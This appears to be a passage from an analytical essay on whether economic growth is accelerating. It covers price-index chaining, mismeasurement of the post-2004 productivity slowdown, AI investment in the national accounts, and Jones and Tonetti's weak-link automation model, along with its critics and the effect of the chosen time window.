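| Updated every year | $100 | $344 | 2.1 |

At 1960 prices, computing makes up nearly all output by 2020, and growth looks almost explosive. The blog reader's model has the same flaw. Fixed 2020 prices have the opposite flaw. At those prices, the computers of 1960 are worth almost nothing and modern ones only $3, so sixty years of progress in computing adds little to measured growth.

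A chained index avoids both problems by measuring growth one year at a time, with weights from that year and the one before, and multiplying the yearly results together. The US national accounts use this method. In the example, computing adds 0.25 percentage points a year to the index's growth, which is computing's 1% share times its growth of about 25% a year (in logarithms).

Real GDP would leave out the computer revolution if it valued past output at fixed recent prices. People sometimes criticize it for this, but chaining removes most of the problem. The World Bank's use of "2015 prices" is less of a concern than it may seem, because the bank fixes the weights of whole countries but takes each country's growth from its own national accounts. Not every country chains its accounts, however, so some of the problem may remain in the world total.

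Fixed weights can also bias studies of parts of the economy. Nordhaus points out that they biased Baumol and his co-authors' finding that fast-improving and stagnant industries kept roughly constant shares of real output.

### What computing has added to growth

In Jones's chart, IT accounts for roughly 3% to 4.5% of American value added from 1985 to 2025. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain this small share with weak links. Broader definitions give larger shares. Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016) puts digital technology industries at about 7.7% of GDP in 2004. Nordhaus gets 11% for 2002, but he adds up the sales of eleven industries, including sales to other firms, so he counts some output twice.

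The price table allows a rough estimate of IT capital's contribution to American growth. Byrne and colleagues put IT at 23.6% of business investment in 1978–95, 30.7% in 1995–2004 and 29.3% in 2004–14. Business investment is about 13% of GDP, so IT investment was about 3% of GDP in the first period and 4% in the others. The estimate assumes that IT capital earned about as much as firms invested in it, and that spending on it grew in line with GDP in current dollars, by about 7%, 5% and 3.5% a year in the three periods. Subtracting the price change from spending growth gives the growth of the real quantity.

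| Estimated contribution of IT capital, percentage points a year | 1978–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official prices | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Liberal alternative prices | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These figures are probably too low, because capital usually earns more than firms invest in it, but they follow the same pattern as more detailed research. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, cites work in which David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attribute the fast productivity growth of 1995–2004 to gains in making and using IT, and the later slowdown to the end of those gains.

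Computing probably contributed less to growth worldwide than in the United States, since poorer countries tend to have less IT capital relative to output. Even at the American rate, its contribution would have explained only a modest part of world growth of about 3% a year, and would have fallen after 2004.

These estimates can test a number in Hanson's model, where cheaper computers directly add 0.7 percentage points to growth (a 2% share times a price fall of 35%). The same calculation for all American IT in 1995–2004 gives 0.24 points at official prices (a 4% share times a price fall of 6.1%) and 0.45 at the liberal ones. For 2004–14, it gives about 0.05 points at official prices and 0.2 at the liberal ones. The fall in the price of computing chips overstates how quickly equipment and software as a whole get cheaper.

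### Whether the accounts hide an acceleration

Errors in the price indexes could reconcile a model of accelerating growth with the data only if those errors had grown over time. If official figures had missed one percentage point of growth in every year since 1960, true growth would have been higher throughout but would still have slowed. Measured world growth fell by 2.1 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s, so unmeasured growth would have to have risen by 2.1 points for true growth to have stayed constant. For true growth to have tripled, as Roodman's estimate of the feedback implies, unmeasured growth would have to have risen by about 12 points.

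Most research on this question concerns a shorter period. American output per hour grew unusually fast from 1995 to 2004 and then slowed sharply. Byrne and colleagues calculate that business output would have been $3 trillion larger in 2015 if the fast growth had continued. They asked whether measuring technology better would make the slowdown disappear. Each row of the table adds corrections to those in the row above.

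| Growth of US output per hour, % a year | 1978–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 1.50 | 3.26 | 1.44 |
| With better prices for computers and communications equipment | 1.62 | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| Also with adjusted prices for software and specialised equipment | 1.71 | 3.64 | 1.63 |
| Also with more spending on training, branding and organisation counted as investment | 1.80 | 3.75 | 1.62 |

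The corrections raise growth in every period, but most in 1995–2004, so they make the slowdown about 0.3 points larger. The final row still shows no upward trend.

The official price index for computers became less accurate after 2004, but GDP depended on it much less, mainly because production moved abroad. Computers and communications equipment made in the United States fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. GDP includes investment but subtracts imports, so if the price index misses some of an imported server's improvement in quality, the accounts understate investment and imports by the same amount and GDP is still correct.

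Better measurement does even less to raise measured growth in total factor productivity (TFP), because computers count first as output and then as an input. Suppose investment in a type of machine is 4% of output, the machines earn 5% of income, and the accounts understate their growth by 10 percentage points a year. Correcting the error adds 0.4 points to output growth. Once the capital stock reflects the faster growth, the correction also adds 0.5 points to the contribution of inputs, so measured TFP growth is 0.1 points lower than before the correction. The economist Dale Jorgenson made this point in 1999, when the US national accounts began to count software as investment.

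Byrne and colleagues have less confidence in prices for software and specialised equipment, which researchers know much less about and which rose to 68% of IT investment in 2004–14. To see how much errors could matter, they assumed that software prices had fallen 5 percentage points a year faster after 2004 than in the official figures, and that the earlier figures were correct. This added only about 0.1 percentage points to growth in output per hour.

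Syverson tested the same explanation in four other ways. He estimated that American output in 2015 was at least $2.7 trillion, or 15%, lower than it would have been at the earlier growth rate. The shortfall was about $8,400 per person.

Productivity growth also slowed in at least two dozen other advanced economies. If unmeasured gains from digital technology explained the slowdowns, countries that made or bought more of it should have had larger measured slowdowns. Syverson found no such relationship across 30 countries. This is evidence against the explanation, although purchases of digital equipment may be a poor guide to how much people benefit from free services.

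He then calculated how much the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to grow to supply all the missing output. Their output per hour would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years, or about 15% a year, and their real value added by six times the measured increase. These industries are too small for that to be plausible, but they could still have supplied a small part of the missing output.

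Syverson also compared the missing output with published estimates of the benefit people get from the internet. Most estimates were no more than a tenth of the missing output. The largest was about a third, under generous assumptions about the value of people's time.

His last test used the fact that total income and total spending on output should be equal. If companies pay workers to make products and then give those products away, measured income should exceed measured output. It did after 2004, by about 0.4% of GDP a year. But the gap first appeared in 1998, when productivity was growing quickly, and it came from unusually high profits, not from wages.

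Syverson does not regard any of these tests as decisive alone, but together with the price corrections, they make it very unlikely that bad measurement explains most of the American slowdown after 2004. They provide less evidence about the slowdown of the 1970s, which some economists also blamed on poorly measured industries. But turning the record since 1960 into an acceleration would require errors several times larger than any correction in the table.

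Earlier statistics missed a lot too, so a fair comparison between decades has to correct both the older and the newer figures. American consumer price statistics included video recorders and mobile phones only about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had fallen by around 80%. In the 1990s, a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that quality improvements missing from consumer prices were worth at least 0.5% a year.

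### Free services

Search engines, maps and social networks are harder to measure, because no price index can correct an output whose price is zero. The late economist Martin Feldstein thought this was a serious problem. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* recalls his observation that telecommunications' share of GDP had hardly changed while phones became thousands of times more powerful. He concluded that low growth estimates failed to reflect this innovation.

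Growth accounting should still capture some of these gains. In the two-good example, sixty years of falling computer prices add to real output even though computing's share stays constant. Services that nobody pays for are harder to measure.

Nordhaus separates business use of IT from consumer use. If a free map helps an airline carry more passengers with the same planes, the extra travel counts in GDP even though the map does not. He calculates that businesses bought 77% of IT goods and services in 2002, while consumer purchases were about 2.5% of GDP. If official figures understated productivity growth for these consumer products by 10% a year, which he considers an upper limit, he concludes that total growth would be only 0.025% a year too low.

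The multiplication is wrong by a factor of ten, since 2.5% of 10% is 0.25%. A quarter of a point a year is about a seventh of the slowdown in output per hour after 2004, which is not negligible but leaves most of the slowdown unexplained. Measurement error could explain the whole quarter-point only if the statistics had been free of this error before the slowdown.

Nordhaus also seems to make a mistake in estimating the value of free time online. He assumes that 245 million adults spend 1.5 hours a day on the internet, a third of it for personal purposes. He values an hour at $18 and assumes it replaces an activity worth half as much, so the net gain is $9 an hour. These assumptions give about $400 billion a year, but he reports $135 billion, which is what applying the one-third twice would give. The corrected figure is about 2.2% of GDP. If the value started at zero in 1995, it would have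 added about 0.11 points a year to growth over twenty years, instead of his 0.04.

Byrne and colleagues cite a larger estimate by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh, who value the extra benefit from free digital services at an average of $25 billion a year for 2002–11, equivalent to about 0.3 points of growth in business output. But Byrne and colleagues argue that this benefit doesn't belong in a measure of what businesses produce. People combine a phone with leisure time to enjoy a video, much as a parent combines a football with an afternoon to enjoy a game with the children. GDP includes the phone and the football but has never included the enjoyment people get from using them.

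Counting advertising-funded services as consumption would change measured growth little. Advertising is a small and fairly stable share of GDP, and it paid for free television long before the internet.

One could instead measure the full benefit of every product, including the difference between what people pay and the most they would have paid. Nordhaus objects that this method has no sensible starting point. People would pay almost anything for water if the alternative were having none, so its benefit is close to infinite. The method would also raise measured growth in earlier periods, when people gained indoor plumbing, anaesthetics and antibiotics. Showing that welfare has accelerated while GDP has not would therefore require valuing those inventions in the same way as smartphones, and estimates that cover only free digital services are not enough.

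### AI chips and data centres

The boom in AI investment is now putting more strain on the same accounting rules. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, find that American investment in software and IT equipment grew at annualised rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters of 2025. For computers and related equipment alone, the rates were 104%, 62% and 46%. In current dollars, IT investment grew faster in the first quarter than at any time since IBM launched its personal computers in the 1980s.

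This spending added much less to GDP than to investment, because factories in Asia make most of the chips and many of the servers. If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that goes on imported equipment, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $30 million. The chip designer's profits and the construction work count towards American GDP, the rest of the output counts towards the GDP of the exporting countries, and world GDP includes all of it.

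Once built, the data centre adds to GDP again by selling services. A chatbot subscription counts as consumption if a household buys it and as an export if a foreign customer does. If an American company buys the service, it counts towards GDP only through what that company produces for its own customers. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that services from new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has so far, if the centres stay as busy and prices hold up. This forecast depends on demand for AI.

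Spending on AI would not necessarily show that AI raises productivity elsewhere in the economy. The Gulf Times article gives the example of marketing departments that use AI to win customers from one another. Their companies may all pay for AI without producing anything more for consumers.

Price indexes could become a larger source of error. Providers charge for AI models by the token, a unit of text about the length of a word, and rent out chips by the hour. A newer model may solve much harder problems at the same price per token, and a newer chip may do far more in an hour. A matched-model index that treats the token or the hour as an unchanging product would miss these improvements. If AI services grew to 1% of GDP and the index missed a 50% yearly improvement in quality, measured growth would be about half a percentage point too low each year. This error would be as large as the biggest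 correction Byrne and colleagues made, and would grow with the industry.

If the price indexes for imported AI chips were too high, GDP would still be right, because the errors in investment and imports cancel, but the accounts would understate how much computing American firms had installed. Growth that came from the extra chips would then appear as TFP. A rise in TFP over the next few years could therefore mean that AI is changing how people work across the economy, or that statisticians have undercounted the hardware.

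## Models in which slow tasks hold back growth

Computing's share of income stayed small even as computers and smartphones became common. One explanation is that output depends on many tasks that can't replace one another. When machines get very good at some of these tasks, the rest become weak links that limit output and account for most of the income.

The idea comes from a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, who also built the population model described earlier. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger partly inspired it, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The shuttle exploded because cold weather had made a rubber seal, called an O-ring, brittle, and better engines would not have prevented the explosion.

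Jones and Tonetti use weak links to explain American growth since 1950 and then to simulate future growth. Their numbers have changed between drafts, and the figures below come from the draft of 29 March 2026 unless another date is given.

### How work moves to machines

Leaving out the weights that make some tasks more important than others, the production function is:

Y = Z · [sum of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

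Yᵢ = mᵢ·Kᵢ + hᵢ·Lᵢ

Y is total output and Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done. Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the machines and workers assigned to the task, and mᵢ and hᵢ are how much of it each machine and each worker can do. Z covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better products. A machine can fully replace a worker within a task, but more of one task is a poor replacement for another because the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3 for σ.

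With two tasks, a σ of 0.5 and Z equal to 1, the first formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If a restaurant does 100 units of cooking and 100 of serving, its output is 50. If cooking becomes unlimited and needs no workers, 1/Y₁ falls to zero and output doubles to 100, but no further improvement in cooking can raise it. If the former cooks become waiters and double the amount of serving, output reaches 200. With a σ of 2, unlimited cooking would make output infinite.

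Firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker who costs $20 an hour sorts 10 parcels an hour, or $2 a parcel, and a machine that costs $60 an hour sorts 20, or $3 a parcel. The firm keeps the worker. When a better machine sorts 30 for the same $60, both cost $2 a parcel and the firm switches. The switch saves nothing at first, but once machines sort 60 parcels an hour, each parcel costs $1 instead of $2. In the model, automation therefore raises productivity only over the years after the switch, as machines improve.

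### What free office work would add

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If those tasks earn a share s of all income, output multiplies by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making it free would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by 0.9% if σ is 0.3. In the draft, cognitive work earns half of labour's two-thirds share of income, so s is a third. Making all of that work free would raise output by 19% if σ is 0.3 (the draft rounds this to 18%). Conversable Economist gives the same 19% for automating half of all economic inputs, but the formula gives 35% for half of all inputs.

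These gains are so small partly because the calculation holds the amount of every other task fixed, as if the former office workers stopped working. If they instead moved to physical work and were as good at it as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of 48% before anyone built more machines. Once investment had brought capital back to its old ratio to output, output would be 2.7 times its original level, a gain far above 19%. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth.

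### Growth since 1950

For the past, Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which workers get better at a given task, plus other productivity growth. Worker improvement is small because the official data already count better education as extra labour. Jones and Tonetti guess, for example, that graduates without a computer are not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

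In American private business from 1950 to 2023, output per unit of labour, corrected for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the model, concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises their measured productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points a year. That leaves −0.1% a year for workers' own improvement at their tasks. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so improvements in machines must account for slightly more than all of that growth. With an average capital share of 35%, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than workers did.

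Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which no new tasks are automated after 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical rate, but only on the tasks they already did that year. Those tasks become abundant and cheap, so capital's share of income falls from about 35% to almost nothing, whereas in reality it rose to 42%. Machine improvements contribute to growth in proportion to that share, so they add less and less. The economy loses 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points of yearly TFP growth, or 87% using unrounded figures.

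The same exercise gives smaller losses for single industries. Freezing automation in 1950 removes 28% of TFP growth in farming, where capital kept a larger share of income. Freezing it in 1987 removes 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computers. The later starting date explains some of the difference, because the loss builds up over time.

The 87% figure describes how the model works more than what a ban on new automation would have done, because Jones and Tonetti assume that inventors would have improved the old machines just as quickly even though nobody could have used the inventions for new tasks. The estimate also depends on what counts as automation. If only the moment when a task switches to machines counts, automation contributed nothing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February,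 puts automation's contribution to past economic growth at around half.

### Which tasks became automated

These results depend on an assumption about which tasks firms automate. Jones and Tonetti assume that, at any given time, the tasks being automated require, on average, at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects, which people do easily, are hard for machines. Tasks that people find hard take them a lot of time, so machines would tend to take over those tasks first.

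This is plausible for calculation, but firms may also automate small, routine tasks because they are simple. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, the 2.4 points in the accounting would fall to 1.2, and nearly all of the estimated lead of machines over workers would disappear.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes reports, to estimate the share of tasks that machines do. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do in principle. The sample instructions, for motor vehicles, also required every task to exist in both 1950 and today. They then asked the tool to estimate how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals, and took a simple average. For private business, the share rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000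 and 81% in 2023.

No official statistic measures this, so a rough estimate is better than none. But it is hard to know how ChatGPT produced its estimate that bookkeeping was 35% automated in 1977. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. That would reveal random errors, but not a bias that appears in every answer.

The possible error matters a great deal, because when Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The rate would be half as high if machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 64% in 2023, only 17 points below the 81% estimated for 2023. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

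The elasticity σ matters less. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation removes at least 57% of TFP growth, and with σ at 0.5 it removes 134%, so TFP would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly from a review of published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. The capital-labour elasticity should be higher than σ, because firms can also respond to a rise in wages by automating another task. Other recent estimates they cite run from 0.4 to 0.7, so 0.3 is reasonable, though Nordhaus's review included estimates above one.

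### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model to simulate growth after 2020. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on finding ideas, which improve machines a lot and workers a little. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Ideas also get harder to find, so research has to grow three times as fast as the stock of ideas.

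The first simulation continues the pattern of private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed at its initial rate.

In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they did in the computer industry. Economic growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

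This second simulation keeps the computer industry's lead of machines over workers but leaves out the baseline, which could account for as much as 9 points of the industry's 12.8% annual TFP growth. If the simulation starts in 2020, its dates are already wrong, since American output per person grew by 1.8% a year from 2019 to 2024, not 4.2%. The 2060 date makes more sense as an estimate that infinite income would come about forty years after machines everywhere started to improve that fast.

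Both simulations have three versions, because past data can't show whether machines will eventually do everything. If they do, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which workers improve. In the middle version, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there. In the private-business simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, even with perfect growth data.

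The table shows how the results have moved in 2026. The last row comes from slides that Jones presented on 1 May.

| Version | Machines' lead over workers, points a year | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | Income above trend in 2060 | Growth in 2040 with computer-like machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | At least 5 | Essentially all | 19% | No simulation |
| March draft | 3.6 | 87% | 13% | 9.6% |
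| May slides | Not stated | Not stated | 15% | 13.0% |

The slow acceleration in the first simulation has survived these changes. The exact figures have not, and they deserve little weight.

### Steady growth first, acceleration later

The model can produce steady growth for a long time because growth depends on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. When the capital share is stable, growth in output per person is roughly:

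worker improvement + other productivity growth + x/(1 − σ)

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If workers never improve and nothing else changes, an x of 1.4% gives growth of 2% a year when σ is 0.3. The number of human tasks halves every fifty years but never reaches zero, so growth can continue at that rate indefinitely.

Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) and Xiaojie Liu had already found a steady path of this kind. Their paper *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024) shows that growth can be steady even when all technical progress takes place in machines. This is surprising because a standard theorem by the economist Hirofumi Uzawa implies that, on a steady path, progress must act as if it made workers more productive. In Jones and Liu's model, automation has this effect because it concentrates workers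 on fewer tasks. Automation also raises capital's share of income, while better machines lower it, and the two effects can cancel out.

Jones and Liu present their model as an explanation for the limited effect of computing on the whole economy, the productivity slowdown and the fall in labour's share of income. But they work out the rate of automation from output data by assuming that automation and better machines are the only sources of growth, so their series for manufacturing can't test that assumption. According to Jones and Tonetti, the series shows little growth since 1960 in how well machines do the average task, which is hard to reconcile with machines having a large and lasting lead over workers.

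Jones and Tonetti get acceleration because x rises in their simulations as ideas accumulate. If x goes up by one percentage point, growth goes up by about 1.4 points. The historical estimates don't show such a rise, even though they cover the period that is supposed to support the model. The ChatGPT figures imply that machines took over about 1.6% of the remaining tasks a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9% from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7% from 2000 to 2023. Errors in such rough data could hide a slow increase.

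Part of the acceleration also comes from an assumption about "other" productivity growth. To match past growth, the model needs this to be −0.6% a year, and Jones and Tonetti let it fade slowly to zero. Removing this drag completely would add 0.6 points to growth, more than the rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. So the feedback from ideas to automation may be responsible for less of the rise than it seems.

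The model fits the past mostly by construction. Jones and Tonetti choose its constants to match the capital share and the automated share of tasks in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023, along with the estimated lead of machines over workers. The −0.6% is the value that makes the rest add up. They set worker improvement at 0.5% a year by "introspection". They do not fit the model to an earlier period, such as 1950–1990, and then test whether it predicts the next thirty years. Its agreement with steady growth therefore suggests that weak links could explain that growth, but it is not a successful prediction.

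Small changes in these constants can change the long-run forecast completely. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. In the version where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth explodes if Φ is above one. If it is below one, growth in income per person eventually settles at:

Φ·n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. For the computer-like economy, Φ is 2.06. For the continuation of the past it is 0.95, which implies eventual growth of 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to approach it.

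The 19% figure means very little because Φ is so close to one that small changes in the inputs alter the result greatly. If research had to grow 3.1 times as fast as ideas instead of 3 times, long-run growth would be about 11%. At 2.8 times, growth would accelerate without limit. If the automation rate were half the ChatGPT estimate and everything else stayed the same, Φ would be about 0.6 and growth would slow to 1.3% a year. With a constant population, the formula gives no long-run growth for any Φ below one.

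### Objections

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a measure of past automation but doubts that it will persuade people who expect AI to transform growth. In the model, ideas improve machines across all tasks at once. Coey expects inventors to concentrate on the tasks that hold output back, because solving those would pay best. This is a good objection to how the model represents research, but inventors had the same incentive throughout the period since 1950, so the measured automation rate already reflects their efforts. The objection gives a reason to expect faster growth only if AI makes it easier than before to aim research at bottlenecks.

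Coey also points out that the model has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. AI might also make research more productive by helping scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments. This objection is important because the model's results are sensitive to Φ. Even a modest, lasting improvement in how well research turns into ideas would move the first simulation from eventual steady growth to an explosion.

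Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a separate input. That would change less than it seems to, because a machine that fully replaces a worker in a task is already in the model as capital. Digital workers would matter if firms could multiply them faster than other machines, or if they could do tasks that only people can do in the model. Coey further suggests that people and machines may work together on bottleneck tasks, so that AI would speed up the human part as well. Jones and Tonetti's March draft came out less than three weeks after this criticism and added the computer-like simulation. The simulation partly answers the complaint that their forecasts ignored recent AI progress, but the draft keeps the structure Coey objected to.

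In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth becomes explosive well before AI can do every task, which also suggests that weak links restrain growth less than Jones and Tonetti think. Much of the disagreement comes from the elasticity, which is about 0.6 in GATE. The table shows how much output would rise if some of the remaining human tasks became free, all workers moved to the others, and investment kept capital proportional to output.

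| Share of human tasks that become free | Output multiple, elasticity 0.3 | Output multiple, elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 27 | 316 |

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks well enough to tell which column is more accurate. But even with an elasticity of 0.3, rapid automation can greatly increase growth. If half of all human tasks became free in five years instead of twenty, the extra growth would be 22% a year instead of 5%.

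McCluskey thinks this speed is the real disagreement. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest simulation in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. He predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of their examples that growth requires.

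By the formula above, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, more than ten times the historical rate. McCluskey thinks the old rate is a poor guide because AI became able to transfer what it learns between tasks only about a decade ago, and the effect is still too small to show in data that end between 2017 and 2023. He cites the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the research organisation METR, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. This claim is the weakest part of his argument because success at computer tasks is only indirect evidence about robots.

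He also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link. Labour would then no longer limit growth, but he expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain. If energy is as hard to replace as Jones and Tonetti think tasks are, a low elasticity would still hold back growth. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about land and natural resources, which AI can't create.

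Jones gives examples of automation that took longer than people expected. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the robot-car race that the American defence research agency DARPA held in 2005. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, with higher pay, because reading scans is only part of their job. Both examples are from before general-purpose robots, so they can't refute McCluskey's forecast. People will be able to check his date for those robots long before they can check the simulated growth paths for 2060 or 2075.

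## How the choice of period changes the result

Whether growth has accelerated depends on which years a study covers. The growth rate of world GDP rose over the last twelve thousand years but fell over the last sixty, though it rose between 1990 and 2007. A researcher who chooses the period after looking at the data can find support for almost any model.

### Five windows

The table shows how growth changed over five periods. The figures before 1960 come from Roodman's series and Maddison's estimates, and the later ones from the World Bank. The two sets convert currencies differently, so small differences between them mean little.

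| Window | Growth of world product | Growth of world output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to today | Up, from 0.04% a year before year 1 to 3.4% since 1960 | Up, from almost zero to 1.9% |
| Year 1 to 1973 | Up, from almost zero before 1000 to about 5% after 1950 | Up, from almost zero to about 3% |
| 1900 to today | Up, from about 2% before 1950 to 3.4% since 1960 | Up, from about 1% to 1.9% |
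| 1960 to today | Down, from 5.1% in the 1960s to 3.0% in the 2010s | Down, from 3.1% to 1.8% |
| 1990 to 2007 | Up, from under 2% in 1991–93 to about 4% in 2004–07 | Up, from about zero to about 3% |

Only the period that starts in 1960 shows a slowdown, in large part because growth in the 1960s was unusually fast. Western Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war. Bombing had destroyed factories and railways but left a skilled workforce, and firms could adopt American methods that they had missed since the 1930s. If a country starts at half its normal output and closes the gap over 25 years, the recovery adds 2.8 percentage points a year to its growth. That boost ends when the gap closes, however fast technology improves. Recovery can't explain all of the decade's fast growth, because American output per person also grew faster in the 1960s than in any later decade.

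Starting in 1970 instead of 1960 removes most of the slowdown in output per person, which grew by 1.9% a year in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 2010s. With a 1980 start, growth in output per person increases, from 1.3% a year in the 1980s to 1.8% in the 2010s. The slowdown in world GDP growth also shrinks, from 2.1 percentage points with a 1960 start to 0.8 with a 1970 start and 0.1 with a 1980 start.

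The window from 1990 to 2007 has the opposite bias. It begins with the collapse of the Soviet economies and a recession in several rich countries, and it ends just before the financial crisis. Much of the rise in between came from catch-up growth, especially in China. American output per person grew by 2.2% a year in the 1990s and only 1.6% from 2000 to 2007. In 2007, someone could have cited these 17 years of world data as evidence that computers were speeding up growth, even though growth was slowing in the United States, which had done most to adopt them.

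In the window from 1900, two world wars and the Depression held down growth before 1950. World growth then peaked in the middle of the window and has fallen since, so "up" in the table means that growth was faster in the second half than in the first, not that it is still rising. American income per person grew by about 2% a year throughout.

Over the longest period, nearly all the increase in output per person came in the last few centuries. Roodman puts income at $400 a person in 10,000 BCE, and Maddison puts it at $444 in year 1. A single increase isn't enough to establish a law of acceleration.

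### A fit that stops in 1973

Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, fit a remarkably simple curve to world product from year 1 to 1973:

G = 17,355,487 / (2005.56 − t)²

G is world product in billions of 1990 dollars at purchasing power parity, and t is the calendar year. The curve reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. It solves the hyperbolic growth equation with a feedback strength B of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55.

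Two equations explain the shape:

dN/dt = a·S·N

dS/dt = b·N·S

N is population, S is what each person produces above subsistence, and a and b are constants. Population and surplus per person each make the other grow faster. N and S both follow a hyperbola, so the total surplus, S times N, follows the square of a hyperbola.

The curve has an R² of 0.9986, meaning that it accounts for 99.86% of the variation in the data, but this figure depends almost entirely on the last few decades. World product was about 160 times as large in 1973 as in year 1, so a 1% error in 1973 is bigger, in dollars, than the whole world economy of year 1. A method that minimises squared errors in dollars therefore gives almost no weight to the early centuries, and the curve fits them badly. The formula gives $4.3 billion for year 1, while Maddison's estimate is $102.5 billion.

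Korotayev and Malkov also try a simple hyperbola, 227,906/(1987 − t), and prefer the squared version because the simple one has a lower R², 0.9956. But the simple hyperbola gives $115 billion for year 1, which is much closer to Maddison's estimate. It implies a B of 1 instead of 0.5 and reaches infinity 18 years earlier. Measuring errors in percentages instead of dollars would give the early centuries far more influence over which curve fits best. Hanson did this by minimising errors in logarithms.

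The early data also involve choices. Korotayev and Malkov replaced Maddison's figure for income in the year 1000 with one based on another scholar's work. For the starting surplus in their two equations, they subtracted an assumed subsistence level of $440 from Maddison's year 1 income of $444.225, which left $4.225. With Maddison's own subsistence level of $400, the surplus would be $44.225, about ten times as large.

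They stop in 1973 because one of their assumptions failed around then. Their equations assume that higher incomes raise population growth, mainly by reducing deaths. That relationship disappeared as world income per person approached $3,000, and at higher incomes it reversed as birth rates fell. Davidson describes the same break in the feedback. But they chose the date decades after the slowdown began, so the close fit up to 1973 can't show that anyone could have predicted when the curve would fail.

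Extended to 2000, the curve gives a world product of $561 trillion, about 15 times the actual figure, and growth of 36% that year. Korotayev and Malkov write that von Foerster's group could have predicted an economic doomsday in 2005 with Maddison's data for the years 1 to 1973. In 1960, however, the group could not have had the data for 1961 to 1973, a period that includes some of the fastest growth on record.

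### How much the early data can show

Long periods include more kinds of economy, but their early figures are few and uncertain. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds that no single hyperbola fits world population, but three separate ones do, for 10,000–500 BC, AD 500–1200 and AD 1400–1950. The first would reach an infinite population around AD 100, the second around 2013 and the third around 2037. AI Impacts found similar shifts when it fitted world product over different centuries.

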